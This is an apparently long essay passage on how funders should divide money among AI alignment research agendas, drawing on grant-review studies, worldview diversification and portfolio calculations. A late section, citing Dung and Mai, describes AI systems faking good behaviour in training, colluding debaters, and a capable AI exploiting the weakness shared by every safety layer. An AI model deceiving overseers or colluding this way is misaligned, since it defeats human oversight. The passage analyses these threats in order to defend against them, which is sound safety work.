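Medical research funders have faced the same choice of reviewers, and economists have studied the results. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li examined almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had recently cited the applicant's work. Review panels have permanent and temporary members with similar qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. She therefore compared applicants who had the same number of close reviewers but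 different numbers of permanent members among them.

Li found that reviewers favoured applicants in their own area but were also better at telling the good ones from the bad. The two effects nearly cancelled out, with expertise slightly outweighing bias. She estimated that removing the influence of reviewers' connections to applicants would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2 to 3%, as measured by later publications and citations. This supports using insiders, but Li's insiders worked in areas whose basic assumptions nobody on the panel seriously doubted, and she could check their judgements against publications and citations. A funder of agent foundations has no such check on whether a result made AI safer.

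In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment at a leading medical research university. They randomly assigned 150 anonymous research proposals to 142 evaluators and collected 2,130 scores. Very novel proposals, which combined topics that earlier papers had rarely or never combined, got lower scores. So did proposals close to the evaluator's own field, the opposite of the favouritism that Li found. This may be because Li's reviewers sat on committees, where they could argue for their field and often knew who had applied, while these evaluators scored anonymous proposals alone. If so, a funder could reduce favouritism by changing how insiders give their opinions, without excluding them.

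The penalty for novelty matters more for a small school of thought. Much of what MIRI submitted fitted badly into existing fields, and Soares said MIRI chose such questions partly because academics would not. An academic panel may mark down the work that makes such a school worth funding. But novelty is not evidence of value, and the experiment could not show whether the novel proposals would have succeeded.

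Reviewers may also disagree too much for a small panel to be reliable. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no closer than two ratings of different applications. The NIH had already funded all 25, some only after revision, so the study tested whether experts can rank good projects against each other, as a funder short of money has to. The usual remedy is to ask more people, but this helps only if they make different mistakes, and four advisers who have recently written a research agenda together may well make the same ones.

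Grantmakers who share a threat model also disagree. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund have differed a fair amount about which alignment agendas look promising. When recruiting managers, the fund has considered the range of their outlooks but given more weight to grantmaking skill and sound judgement. If the managers' ratings vary as much as those of the cancer reviewers, an agent theorist's chance of a grant could depend a good deal on which manager reads the application.

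## What is worldview diversification, and does it carry over to alignment agendas?

A funder that can't tell which of its reviewers is right can back several outlooks at once. Open Philanthropy adopted this policy for causes as different as malaria, factory farming and pandemics. Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder and former chief executive, gave the reasons in *Worldview Diversification* (2016).

A worldview, as Karnofsky uses the term, is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. It usually combines beliefs about facts, morality and method, such as how far to trust a calculation whose inputs are guesses. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. The shares need not be equal, and Karnofsky did not propose specific ones.

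### The argument

Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that its top charity could prevent the loss of one year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years. The campaigns are then 10,000 times as good as the charity if a hen's year matters as much as a human's, 100 times as good if it matters a hundredth as much, and worthless if hens don't matter. The two are roughly equal only if the weight given to a hen's year falls within a narrow range.

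One worldview is therefore probably far better than the other, and a funder could fund only the one it thinks is better. Investors diversify because losing everything would ruin them, but a foundation is not ruined if its grants do no good. Karnofsky agreed that a foundation should be risk neutral, meaning it should care only about the expected amount of good. For such a funder, a 1% chance that one worldview is 10,000 times better than the others is reason enough to focus on it.

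His defence of diversification starts from unusually deep uncertainty about several plausible worldviews. He thought any of them might look best to Open Philanthropy if it reasoned better about information it already had. One sign of this was that some intelligent people who knew the arguments for each worldview still rejected it.

Karnofsky also needed the worldviews to have expected values in "the same ballpark", which is hard to reconcile with the hens. Some people argue that the far future is the best bet even if the case for it is 99% likely to be misguided, because so much is at stake if the case is right. Karnofsky did not treat such calculations as the last word, because he was also uncertain about the method behind them, though he admitted that this uncertainty was difficult to model. Someone who trusts the calculations can reasonably reject the "same ballpark" premise, and the expected-value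 argument for diversification fails without it.

The remaining premise is that returns diminish steeply. Karnofsky guessed that tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities in an area such as AI risk or farm animal welfare, and that beyond that point, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. But he saw little sign of diminishing returns in cash transfers to the global poor.

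### Ten worldviews and one budget

Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as the others. If the budget has ten equal parts and one part does one unit of good in an ordinary worldview, putting one part into each worldview yields 5 + 9 = 14 units. Putting all ten parts into the best worldview yields only 2 × 5 = 10 units, because ten times the money does twice the good. Spreading the money evenly therefore does 40% more good, even for a funder who doesn't mind risk and knows which worldview is best.

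This funder can do better still by equalizing marginal value across worldviews. On one curve that matches Karnofsky's guess, x parts of the budget do a × x^0.301 units of good, where a is 5 for the best worldview and 1 for the others. Ten times the money then does twice as much good, since 10^0.301 is 2. Marginal value is equal when each worldview's money is proportional to a^1.43. Since 5^1.43 is 10, the best worldview gets ten times as much as each of the others, or 10/19 of the budget, and the total is about 15.7 units.

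| Situation | All on the best guess | Even spread | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worldview is 5 times as good as the rest | 10 | 14 | 15.7 |
| One worldview is 1,000 times as good as the rest | 2,000 | 1,009 | 2,001 |
| One looks 5 times as good, but an unknown one of the ten is really 1,000 times as good and another is worthless | 208 | 1,011 | 1,011 |

When the funder knows that one worldview is 1,000 times as good as the rest, the best split gives it 99.95% of the money. Under Karnofsky's guess about returns, backing only the best worldview does more good than an even spread once that worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest. He said that a difference of orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns.

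The last row is also Karnofsky's idea. The funder's estimates contain two big mistakes, and it does not know where they are. Backing only the best guess funds the outstanding worldview one time in ten, while an even spread always funds it. Large differences between worldviews therefore favour concentration if the funder knows what they are, and diversification if it does not. If the unknown differences are this large, the funder should also spend a lot on finding out which worldview is outstanding.

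All these figures depend on steeply diminishing returns. If ten times the money did more than 2.8 times as much good, backing only the best worldview would beat an even spread in the first row too.

### Arguments that need no common scale

Adding up units across worldviews assumes that the worldviews share a unit. Karnofsky doubted this, writing that worldviews might be incommensurate to a significant degree. He had other arguments that do not need a common scale.

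One argument for worldview diversification considers what people with different values would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", before knowing how rich each of them would be. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the others will put some money into everyone's favourite cause, up to some point of diminishing returns. With ten people and the returns above, the rich person's own cause gets a tenth of the money but still does half the good it would have done with all of it. The other nine gain far more than the rich person loses, since their causes might otherwise get nothing. Each person judges the deal by their own standard, so nobody has to compare the value of helping hens with the value of helping humans.

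Another argument is option value. Open Philanthropy's opinions had changed before and would probably change again, and building up staff and knowledge in a field takes years. A funder that already works on several causes can quickly expand whichever comes to look best. It can also be useful to donors whose best guess differs from its own. If it makes ten very different long-shot bets and none succeeds, it has some evidence that its judgement is poor.

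Karnofsky recommended diversification to relatively large funders that could transform several fields. He did not think it made sense for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### From worldviews to buckets

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, applied worldview diversification to budgeting. Under what he called the default approach, a funder scores every grant on one measure, such as lives improved per dollar. He expected this to put nearly all the money behind one worldview. Under the diversifying approach, the funder divides its capital into buckets, each with its own measure of a good grant and its own test for whether to spend now or save.

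Rankings on a single measure can also reverse depending on its unit, as they did for the donor with two moral views. If a funder sees a 10% chance that animals matter morally and measures everything in human lives, chickens get enough expected weight to dominate its near-term giving. If it measures everything in chicken lives, humans dominate, because a human is worth an astronomical number of chickens on the human-centred view. Karnofsky found measuring in human lives more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing between the two.

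The update also defended taking rare bargains. Suppose a funder is spending $100 million on hens and estimates that this does 2,500 times as much good per dollar as its usual grants for humans. It then finds a $1 million medical grant that does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as those usual grants. On a single measure, the hens would still be the better use of the money, but Open Philanthropy saw a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment.

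At least 50% of the money would likely go to improving the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", such as GiveWell's recommendations. Policy and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year. Karnofsky called an equal division between two worldviews "blunt and unprincipled". He wanted shares to reflect how plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and what deals the worldviews might make if they were people.

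Work on AI risk belonged to the long-term buckets, along with pandemic prevention. Open Philanthropy planned to judge all grants in those buckets by how much they improved the odds of a good long-term future. So it kept a single measure for all work on AI risk, and the plan reserved no money for particular schools of alignment research.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on these allocations at Open Philanthropy, defended the policy as an institutional strategy in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021). She was not sure that it had a rigorous philosophical justification, but she did not want Open Philanthropy's bet on thoughtful, analytical philanthropy to depend on one very specific idea of what doing good means. The teams also had different strengths. She described the long-term team as trying to be the best utilitarian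 philosophers they could be, and the near-term team as trying to be the best utilitarian economists.

Cotra described three ways to set the shares: by how much is at stake, by how plausible each worldview is, or by "fairness agreements". A fairness agreement treats the worldviews as parties that each start with a third of the money and make deals before anyone knows the facts. If extinction then turned out to be extremely unlikely, the long-term worldview should give up some of its money, because it would have agreed to do so in exchange for more money if extinction had turned out to be likely. Cotra wanted to mix all three methods but was wary of relying on fairness agreements, because they depend on what the worldviews would have expected beforehand. For example, nobody knows whether today's factory farms cause more suffering than one should have expected at the start of the Industrial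 Revolution.

The organisation has since changed its main argument for diversifying. *Worldview Diversification*, an explainer announced in the newsletter that launched the Coefficient Giving name, treats incommensurable values as the most compelling reason to diversify and expected value as an additional one. It lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and concern for animals. Coefficient generally sets each worldview's share of funding by how credible it finds that worldview overall, and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". All alignment research still falls under one worldview, global catastrophic risk.

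### Do the premises hold inside one field?

Karnofsky argued for worldview diversification across causes whose supporters often have different goals. Because supporters of different alignment agendas mostly share the same goal, his premises need to be tested again for alignment.

Similar expected values are more plausible for alignment agendas than for philanthropic causes. The moral weight of a chicken can multiply the value of a cause by 10,000 or by zero, but agent theorists and interpretability researchers are trying to prevent the same catastrophe. Their agendas differ in how likely they are to work, how much they would help and how many people already work on them. If a donor gives one agenda a 40% chance of being relevant and an otherwise identical one 5%, the first is eight times as good in expectation, which is still below the factor of nine in Karnofsky's example. Agendas can be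 much further apart, though. A theory that won't be ready until 2040 is worth almost nothing to a donor who is sure that dangerous AI will arrive in 2028.

The uncertainty is deep in alignment too, as Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI showed. But Coefficient defends diversification between causes partly by arguing that more information would not settle the disagreements. In alignment, more information could settle whether a particular interpretability tool detects deception, and perhaps whether future AI systems will resemble today's. Open Philanthropy allowed for this difference in its 2018 update, where it said it would have to consider how far to treat worldviews as agents with different goals and how far as empirical beliefs with probabilities.

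Alignment agendas mostly fit the second description, so a funder can use probabilities, and a grant that tests an assumption may be worth more than one that relies on it. Open Philanthropy also treated some disagreements between causes this way. It planned a "worldview investigations" function to examine debatable beliefs behind its priorities, and Cotra spent much of her time forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, because the answer could change its budgets. Disagreements over method are harder to research because the schools disagree about what would count as a test.

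Diminishing returns probably set in sooner for an agenda than for a cause. Only three people work full time on the learning-theoretic agenda, and a funder with a much larger budget could not quickly find many more who are able to. Karnofsky's estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year was meant to hold for about a decade, which is now over, and Coefficient now gives far more. His estimate doesn't show whether the field has grown enough to use the extra money well or whether the last dollars do much less good than the first ones did.

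Returns can also increase at first. Suppose each of ten agendas produces nothing until it has $2 million a year, enough for a team whose members can check one another's work. A funder with $10 million a year would get five working teams by funding five agendas, but none by spreading the money evenly over all ten. Staff time may have a threshold too. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time employee on each cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback. By that standard, ten agendas would need ten specialists. Hazell estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work full time.

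The veil of ignorance adds least to the case for splitting money among alignment agendas. An agent theorist who became convinced that interpretability was the better way to prevent a catastrophe would want her share of the money to go to interpretability, whereas someone who cares mainly about animals would not give up their share on learning that a malaria charity works well. Behind the veil, schools with a common goal would therefore agree to fund whatever works best, which is the expected-value rule again. They would want guaranteed shares only if they expected never to agree on what works. A school might refuse to guarantee anything to another whose research it thought was dangerous, for instance because it made models more powerful without making them safer.

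The option value argument carries over best. Soares thought the mathematical intuition behind MIRI's choice of problems was very hard to pass on, so a school that closes may be difficult to restart from its papers. Keeping a few of its researchers employed costs little. But this argument justifies only a minimum level of support and doesn't help decide how to divide the rest of the budget.

Coefficient does fund researchers who disagree. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen called this "a feature of our approach, not a bug". They explained that in the early years nobody knew which interventions would help, so Open Philanthropy gave grantees a lot of freedom to pursue what they found promising. Coefficient still aims to support people who disagree with it and with one another, so that the best ideas can win over time.

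This differs from the case for diversifying between causes. Ideas can win over time only if evidence eventually distinguishes them, and Coefficient doesn't expect evidence to settle the choice between animal welfare and global health. Coefficient's examples fit this reasoning. Two groups Open Philanthropy had funded reached opposite conclusions about whether language models help people make biological weapons, though under somewhat different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute won the top prize in an essay contest for a paper that strongly challenged Open Philanthropy's views on AI risk. Neither example shows Coefficient dividing money between rival alignment agendas. The MIRI grants come closer, since Open Philanthropy kept funding research it mostly doubted.

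### What fixed shares cost

A funder could still give each school its own budget. A specialist in each school would choose its grants, so an interpretability researcher would not have to judge a theorem. The leadership would only have to compare schools when setting the budgets.

Nuño Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed shares waste money. His example is a funder that gives the same amount to each of two causes every year. One year, its choices imply that a unit of good in the first cause is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units in the second. The next year brings different applications, and the same shares imply a value outside this range.

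The objection applies to alignment as well. Suppose interpretability and theory have fixed budgets, and in the first year interpretability has the better applicants. The last $1 million would buy four useful interpretability results or one useful theorem. In the second year theory has the better applicants, and the last $1 million would buy one result or four theorems. If the funder moves $1 million from theory to interpretability in the first year and moves it back in the second, it ends up with three more results and three more theorems. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes something better and nothing worse. It doesn't depend on how much a theorem is worth, so the funder should make these transfers even if it can't compare theorems with interpretability results.

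Some of the loss disappears if schools can save. Money in the 2018 buckets could be held back for better opportunities, so the theorists could keep $1 million in the first year and buy four theorems with it in the second. Interpretability would still need to borrow in the first year, but a school that expects to make better grants later should be glad to lend. Stable budgets also have benefits that Sempere's example leaves out. Open Philanthropy found that they helped its specialists plan and meant it didn't have to compare every grant with every other. Grantees presumably benefit too, since few people join a school whose funding may halve next year.

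Sempere said he had little insight into Open Philanthropy's inner workings, and that its actual scheme was probably more sophisticated than the one he criticised. He regards trades between worldviews as a hack and prefers estimating their relative value directly. Sempere, who works for an organisation that develops such estimates, concedes that they are "very rudimentary" for speculative work on the long-term future, but thinks better ones would cost a large foundation less than $10 million.

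A critic asked whether the organisation would move money if animal welfare proved orders of magnitude more cost-effective than global health. Oehlsen, who then led grantmaking for global health and wellbeing, replied that her team was unsure whether to equalise marginal returns between the two or keep diversifying. Funders should by default equalise marginal returns across alignment agendas, because the reasons against it mostly concern values.

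Shares can also depend on how the funder groups the agendas. Arb Research sorts 74 agendas into five families, including a miscellaneous one. An equal share for each family would give theory 20% of the money, while an equal share for each agenda would give it 12%, since nine of the 74 are theoretical. With equal shares, a school could get more money by splitting in two. Setting shares by plausibility avoids this if only one of the worldviews can be true, because the probabilities of the two halves add up to the probability of the whole. But interpretability and theory could both turn out to be useful, or both useless, so their probabilities of being useful need not add up to any fixed total.

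### Bargaining instead of fixed shares

Philosophers have developed a more formal version of the deals Karnofsky imagined. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, treat someone who is unsure between moral theories as a group of negotiators, one for each theory. They apply a version of the Nash solution, a standard rule from bargaining theory that selects the outcome with the largest product of gains. Each side's gain is how much better it does than if the talks failed. A more plausible theory gets more bargaining power.

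The rule solves the problem of units for the donor with two moral views. The donor scored the theory grant at 10 and the interpretability grant at 4 on the first view, and at 1 and 3 on the second. If a share t of the money goes to theory and the rest to interpretability, and points rise in proportion to money, the totals are 4 + 6t on the first view and 3 − 2t on the second. Suppose the views have equal bargaining power and neither grant is made without an agreement. The product of the totals is largest when t is 5/12, so theory gets 42% of the money. Multiplying the second view's points by ten doesn't change this split.

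The result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If the money would then be divided equally, neither view can gain without the other losing, and theory gets 50%. Real negotiators usually know what they would be left with if talks failed, but there is no such fact about two moral views held by one person. Sempere similarly objects that if worldviews traded, their exchange rates would reflect things like negotiating skill.

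Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that their model behaved in many of the ways they had hoped, but so did a version of the rival approach, which puts the theories' scores on a common scale and averages them. They left open which is better. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a variant in which each theory gets a share of the person's resources in proportion to its plausibility and can then bargain with the others. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor whose two theories agree on everything except which charity to support. One initially plausible proposal in the paper is that she give 60% of her earnings to global health charities.

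All of these methods were designed for moral disagreements. Schools that disagree about facts can also bet against each other. Suppose interpretability researchers see a 70% chance that their tools will catch a deception deliberately planted in a new model by the end of next year, and agent theorists see a 20% chance. They could agree that the losing side gives the other $1 million of its next budget. The interpretability researchers would expect to gain $400,000 and the theorists $600,000, so both should accept, and the money would go to the school with the better forecast. But a theorist could lose the bet and still think that catching a planted deception proves little about what a superintelligence could hide.

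## How would a funder hedge across threat models?

A funder can hedge across threat models by dividing its money so that some useful work exists whichever model proves right. The best division depends on how likely each threat model is, how much each agenda would help if that model were right, and how quickly returns diminish. The funder can use its own probabilities for the threat models, since it has to make this year's grants before any event settles the bets between opposing schools.

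### A worked portfolio

Suppose alignment will turn out to be easy, middling or hard, much like the target cases that Arb Research assigns to agendas. A funder with 10 units of money gives these cases probabilities of 50%, 35% and 15%, then scores three agendas by how much good the first unit of money would do in each case. The numbers are illustrative.

| Agenda | Easy (50%) | Middling (35%) | Hard (15%) | Expected score |
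|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight by training | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.05 |
| Theory | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.20 |

The expected score weights each world's score by its probability, so for oversight it is 0.5 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 2.35. Returns grow with the square root of funding, so four units of money do twice as much good as one.

If an agenda's expected score is a, then x units of money do a√x units of good, and the marginal value, the rate at which a little more money adds good, is a/(2√x). The marginal value is the same for all three agendas when √x is proportional to a, so each agenda's money should be proportional to a². The squares are 5.52, 4.20 and 1.44, which gives oversight 49% of the money, interpretability 38% and theory 13%. Theory gets a share even though the funder thinks there is an 85% chance that it will be useless.

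A more pessimistic funder might accept every score in the table but give the three worlds probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. The expected scores become 1.1, 1.9 and 4.0, and the best shares become about 6%, 17% and 77%.

### Why a donor spreads money

Unlike an investor, a risk-neutral donor has no reason to give up expected good for a steadier result. The donor in the example spreads money only because returns diminish. Ten units of money divided in the best proportions do 10.6 units of expected good, compared with 7.4 if all ten go to oversight. If ten units of money did ten times as much good as one, spending them all on oversight would do 23.5 units of good, and moving any of the money elsewhere would lower the total.

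The first funder's portfolio happens to do about the same amount of good in all three worlds (10.8, 10.0 and 11.0). The pessimist's portfolio does 4.4 if alignment is easy, 6.0 if it is middling and 23.5 if it is hard. A steadier portfolio, which an investor might want, would do less good on average by the pessimist's own estimates.

A funder may also be too small for diminishing returns to matter. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, gives the example of a grantmaker choosing between treating malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and treating childhood cancer in the United States. The grantmaker should fund only malaria until another dollar spent on it saves no more children than a dollar spent on cancer, and Oehlsen notes that no existing philanthropy is large enough to reach that point. In the portfolio above, every agenda gets money from the start because, on a square-root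 curve, the first dollar to any agenda is worth more than any later one.

The square-root curve is an assumption, though there is some reasoning behind it. If a funder takes the best opportunities first, and a quarter as many opportunities meet a standard twice as high, the funder must spend four times as much before the value of its next dollar halves, which is the square-root curve. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives the general rule and reports two curves that Open Philanthropy has used. For GiveWell's charities, Open Philanthropy chose a flatter curve, on which quadrupling the money lowers marginal value by about 40%. For grantmaking in general, its default was a logarithmic curve, on which quadrupling the money lowers marginal value by 75%.

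With the first funder's probabilities, theory would get 9% of the money on the flatter curve and 21% on the logarithmic one, instead of 13%. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose model Open Philanthropy cited for its default, replied to the post that he still found something like it natural for the difficulty of research breakthroughs. He allowed that research funding might follow a different curve, since a funder known to pay for mediocre research will find a lot of it.

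### Filling gaps

Most funders enter a field that others already fund. Suppose one funder has put 10 units into oversight, and a newcomer with 10 units accepts that funder's probabilities and scores. If the newcomer copied the ideal portfolio, it would give 4.9 units to oversight, 3.8 to interpretability and 1.3 to theory.

The newcomer should instead ask how to divide the field's 20 units. The ideal split is 9.9 for oversight, 7.5 for interpretability and 2.6 for theory. Oversight already has slightly more than that, so the newcomer should give it nothing and put about 7.4 units into interpretability and 2.6 into theory. This adds 7.5 units of good, compared with 7.0 from copying. The newcomer therefore gives nothing to the agenda it considers most valuable, and anyone who inferred its opinions from its grants would be wrong.

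Gap-filling gains more when the field is more lopsided. If the others had put 100 units into oversight, gap-filling would do 27% more good than copying. Philanthropists who shared these estimates would then put about 76 units into interpretability and 26 into theory before giving oversight anything. The real situation may be closer to this lopsided case, since the AI companies already pay hundreds of people to train models to behave.

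Once the field's funding is close to the best division among agendas, however, a small donor can give everything to one agenda and do almost as much good as by splitting the money. The field as a whole can be hedged even if no single funder is, and funders who specialise don't have to learn to judge every kind of research.

To fill gaps, a funder has to know what others will do. Two funders who both value theory may each leave it to the other, and then nobody funds it. A newcomer can't tell which gaps the OpenAI Foundation has filled, for example, without a published list of its grants.

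There will probably be many newcomers. According to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. The money is for all causes, and nobody knows how much will go to alignment. If many of these donors copy the largest funder's choices, they will widen the gaps that a newcomer should fill.

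A crash in the value of AI companies would create funding gaps even in agendas that look well funded now. One person Chen consulted wondered whether this would matter much, because money for AI safety might be worth far less then. A careful funder who fills gaps would need to estimate the probability of such a crash as well as the probabilities of the threat models.

### Where would the probabilities come from?

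Nobody can check whether the chance of a hard world is 15% or 50%, so it helps to know how much worse the result would be if a funder guessed wrong. This table shows the expected result of each portfolio as a share of the best achievable, under the optimist's probabilities (50%, 35% and 15%) and the pessimist's (20%, 30% and 50%). Each portfolio is written as its shares for oversight, interpretability and theory, in that order.

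| Portfolio | By the optimist's probabilities | By the pessimist's |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist's best (49%, 38%, 13%) | 100% | 74% |
| Pessimist's best (6%, 17%, 77%) | 74% | 100% |
| Best for the average of the two (22%, 29%, 50%) | 91% | 95% |
| Equal thirds | 97% | 89% |
| All oversight | 70% | 24% |
| All theory | 36% | 88% |

Splitting the budget into equal thirds does surprisingly well, losing 3% under one set of probabilities and 11% under the other. A funder that can't choose between the two sets can average them and lose at most 9%. A hedged funder therefore loses much less from moderate errors in the probabilities than one who puts everything into a single agenda. But the table's value of 8 for theory in a hard world is also an assumption, and a funder could be just as wrong about that.

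No AI safety funder appears to publish its probabilities for different threat models, or the share of its money that goes to each. Funders in other areas commonly publish how they divide their money. The Gates Foundation recently pledged $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026) reports that 40% will go to education, 40% to healthcare, and 10% each to agriculture and digital projects such as language data. Grants are harder to sort by threat model than by field, because one interpretability grant might help against both misuse and loss of control.

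Open Philanthropy came closest to an explicit calculation in its global health work. Its staff converted health and income gains into a single unit, counting a doubling of anyone's income for a year as about $35,000, whatever they earned before. They then tried to equalise marginal returns. This method assumes that the costs and outcomes of different programmes are similar enough to compare, and Oehlsen expressly leaves global catastrophic risks and farm animals out of her account of it.

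If a funder doesn't publish its probability estimates, outsiders can't tell whether it gives little to theory because it thinks alignment is unlikely to be hard, because it thinks theory wouldn't help if it were, or because it hasn't found good applicants. Publishing even rough probabilities would help newcomers fill gaps and let researchers dispute the specific numbers they think are wrong.

### When the schools supply the scores

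A grantmaker who doesn't understand agent theory may have to ask agent theorists how much their work would help in a hard world. The theorists benefit from giving a high answer, and exaggerating can increase theory's share sharply because shares depend on the square of the expected score. If they raise their score from 8 to 16, theory's share goes from 13% to 37% under the optimist's probabilities.

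Researchers who rate their own agenda highly may well be sincere, since people who think a problem is solvable tend to be the ones who work on it. Asking each school to score the others removes the conflict of interest, but outsiders often undervalue work whose point they don't see, as some of MIRI's reviewers may have done.

Debating probabilities doesn't solve this problem, because the calculation uses only the product of a world's probability and the agenda's score in that world. Theory's expected score is 1.2 whether the hard world has a 15% chance and theory scores 8 in it, or the hard world has a 30% chance and theory scores 4. If researchers lose an argument about how likely their threat model is, they can restore their funding by claiming that their work would help more. A funder should therefore fix the scores before discussing the probabilities, and have different people set each.

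### Agendas that fail together

A portfolio approach adds up the good that each agenda does separately. This suits agendas that solve different problems, but many safety techniques protect against the same catastrophe. A second technique helps only if it works in some of the cases where the first one fails.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same conditions, the chance of catastrophe stays at 10%. A funder should therefore sometimes prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are independent of the existing technique's. For example, if the existing technique fails 10% of the time, adding one that also fails 10% of the time, in the same cases, leaves the risk at 10%.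 Adding one that fails half the time, independently of the first, cuts the risk to 5%.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven general conditions that might defeat them, such as AI systems that learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Three of the techniques, which train a model using human ratings, AI ratings, or supervision by a weaker model, are vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if the behaviour that a model learns in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would be reluctant to adopt it.

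The most promising pair in their analysis is debate and representation engineering, which come from different schools. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive system but would fail if the two colluded. Representation engineering, an interpretability method, changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal representation of concepts such as honesty. Collusion doesn't affect it, but early deception might, and dangerous generalisation is the only threat to both methods.

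This is a better reason to fund interpretability alongside oversight than a general preference for variety, though the evidence is thin. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on reasoning instead of experiments. Their text and summary table are also inconsistent about whether a seventh technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion. Independence is also hard to achieve against an intelligent opponent. A very capable AI could look for the one weakness that every layer shares, so ten weak layers may protect less than they would if their failures were independent.

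Shared weaknesses also affect how a funder should list agendas. If the worked portfolio listed interpretability as two agendas with identical scores, the two would together get 55% of the money instead of 38%. That is right if each would do as much good as the original single agenda, regardless of the other. If both rest on the same assumption about how models store concepts, the second adds much less, and the funder should treat them as one.

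### Minimum scale and short timelines

On a square-root curve, a grant of any size does some good, but real teams have a minimum size. Suppose theory achieves nothing with a grant of less than two units. The optimist's best portfolio gives theory 1.3, so the funder must either round up to two or drop it. Rounding up does 10.5 units of good, almost the same as before, while dropping theory does 9.9.

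With these numbers, rounding up to the minimum is better if the minimum is below about 45% of the budget. A funder with 10 units should pay for the theory team, but one with only 4 should not, unless another funder will share the cost. If someone else has already given the team 1.5 units, the next half unit is worth far more than any other grant on the list, because the first 1.5 achieves nothing without it.

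*Regranting in 2026* (2026) claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, since everyone has a few contacts or areas of knowledge that the professionals lack. This suggests that a funder could use part-time grantmakers to reach the smaller agendas without hiring a specialist for each. The claim is plausible, but the post was written to persuade donors to give budgets to such grantmakers.

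Deadlines can cut an agenda's share by a much larger proportion than its chance of success. If theory has only a 50% chance of being finished before dangerous AI arrives, its expected score halves to 0.6 and its share falls from 13% to under 4%, though the pessimist would still give it 45%.

Theory is useful only if alignment is hard, so the relevant probability is the chance that theory is ready in time in that case. Alignment may well be hardest when AI progress is fastest, because there is less time to correct mistakes. If theory had a 50% chance of being ready overall but only a 20% chance if alignment is hard, its share would fall below 1% for the optimist. A funder that estimates difficulty and timing separately and then multiplies them would miss this connection.

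Improving the estimates also delays grants. *When you donate can matter more than where* cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, and concludes that helping a safety project start three months earlier is very valuable. The post was written in support of part-time grantmakers. Three months matter less to a project that needs ten years, but for one that can finish in a year, a quick grant based on rough probabilities may be better than a slow one based on careful estimates.

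### Spreading or concentrating

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna made an early case for spreading money across research agendas. She observed that researchers differ in how closely they expect future AI to resemble current systems, and in whether they expect one unified agent or many separate modules. She thought a line of research was worthwhile if it helped to cover the reasonable assumptions. MIRI's work was controversial, but it combined assumptions that nobody else was exploring. This argument for filling gaps was especially persuasive when the whole field received about $9 million a year. She also suggested that grantmakers could filter proposals for quality and then choose among the remaining ones by lottery.

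A funder who hedges across the known assumptions is still exposed to the ones nobody has thought of. Krakovna's list of neglected assumptions included modular AI systems and less popular learning algorithms, but not the possibility that general-purpose AI would grow out of models trained to predict text. She did warn about unknown unknowns. A funder can respond to them only by keeping some money and some adaptable researchers uncommitted.

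AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, uses a probability calculation to argue for neglected approaches. If 100 neglected approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is. With 1,000 approaches, the chance is over 99%.

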